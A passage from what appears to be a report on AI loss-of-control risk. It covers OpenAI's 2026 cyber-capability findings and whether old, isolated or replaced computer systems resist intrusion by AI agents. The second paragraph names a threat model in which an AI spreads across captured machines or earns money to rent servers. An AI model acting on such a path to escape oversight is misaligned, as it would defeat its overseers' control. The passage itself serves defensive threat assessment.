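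In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which shows how the company meets new laws in California and the EU and has a section on loss of control. In August, OpenAI began to rewrite its Preparedness Framework, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the company's stronger safeguards that month to the Hugging Face incident and early signs that its Astra model might reach the top cybersecurity threshold. By September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra did reach it, which means, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, that the model can find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance.

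Tracking cyber abilities covers much of what an AI would need to spread across captured machines, but much less of what it would need to earn money and rent a server, which requires no hacking.

### Whether age protects a system or exposes it

Public evidence is mixed on whether old systems are safer from attack. *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (Clark, Frei and colleagues, 2010) studied how quickly people found security flaws in widely used software. It concluded that the time to the first discovery depended mainly on how familiar people were with the system, so unfamiliarity protected software for a while. But it also found that old code carried over into new versions was a major source of flaws. If AI agents can become familiar with a system in hours, the protection from unfamiliarity will be much shorter.

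Old code can be safer than new code if people maintain it. In 2024, Google estimated that five-year-old code in its Android and Chromium projects had 3.4 to 7.4 times fewer memory-related security flaws per line than new code, because people had been finding and fixing them. A program whose last maintainer has retired no longer gets those fixes.

The WannaCry worm, which disrupted hospitals across England in May 2017, shows that a computer's age alone is a poor guide to its vulnerability. Kaspersky found that about 98% of the infected computers ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported, although many people blamed Windows XP, which had lost support in 2014. Microsoft had released a fix two months before the attack, but the owners of the infected computers had not installed it. Researchers later found that XP machines tended to crash instead of spreading the worm. Their age gave them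 some accidental protection, but the crashes still left them unusable.

Isolation protects computer systems more reliably than age does. Senior American commanders have judged the cyber threat to today's nuclear command systems to be fairly small, largely because the old equipment has few connections. Most organisations can't assume their own systems are as isolated. In a 2024 survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, only 16% of organisations had industrial or safety systems that were physically separate from other networks.

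A defender can reasonably infer that a stranger would struggle to redirect an undocumented payments program without being noticed. But the server it runs on may still be easy to enter, and an intruder may still be able to shut the system down. A long record without known break-ins is also weak evidence of security, because human attackers may never have thought the system worth their time.

Replacing the system also has mixed effects. A supported platform gets security updates and usually better monitoring, which would close some of the ways in. But AI agents may also know the new platform well from training, which would make it easier to use for any that still got in.
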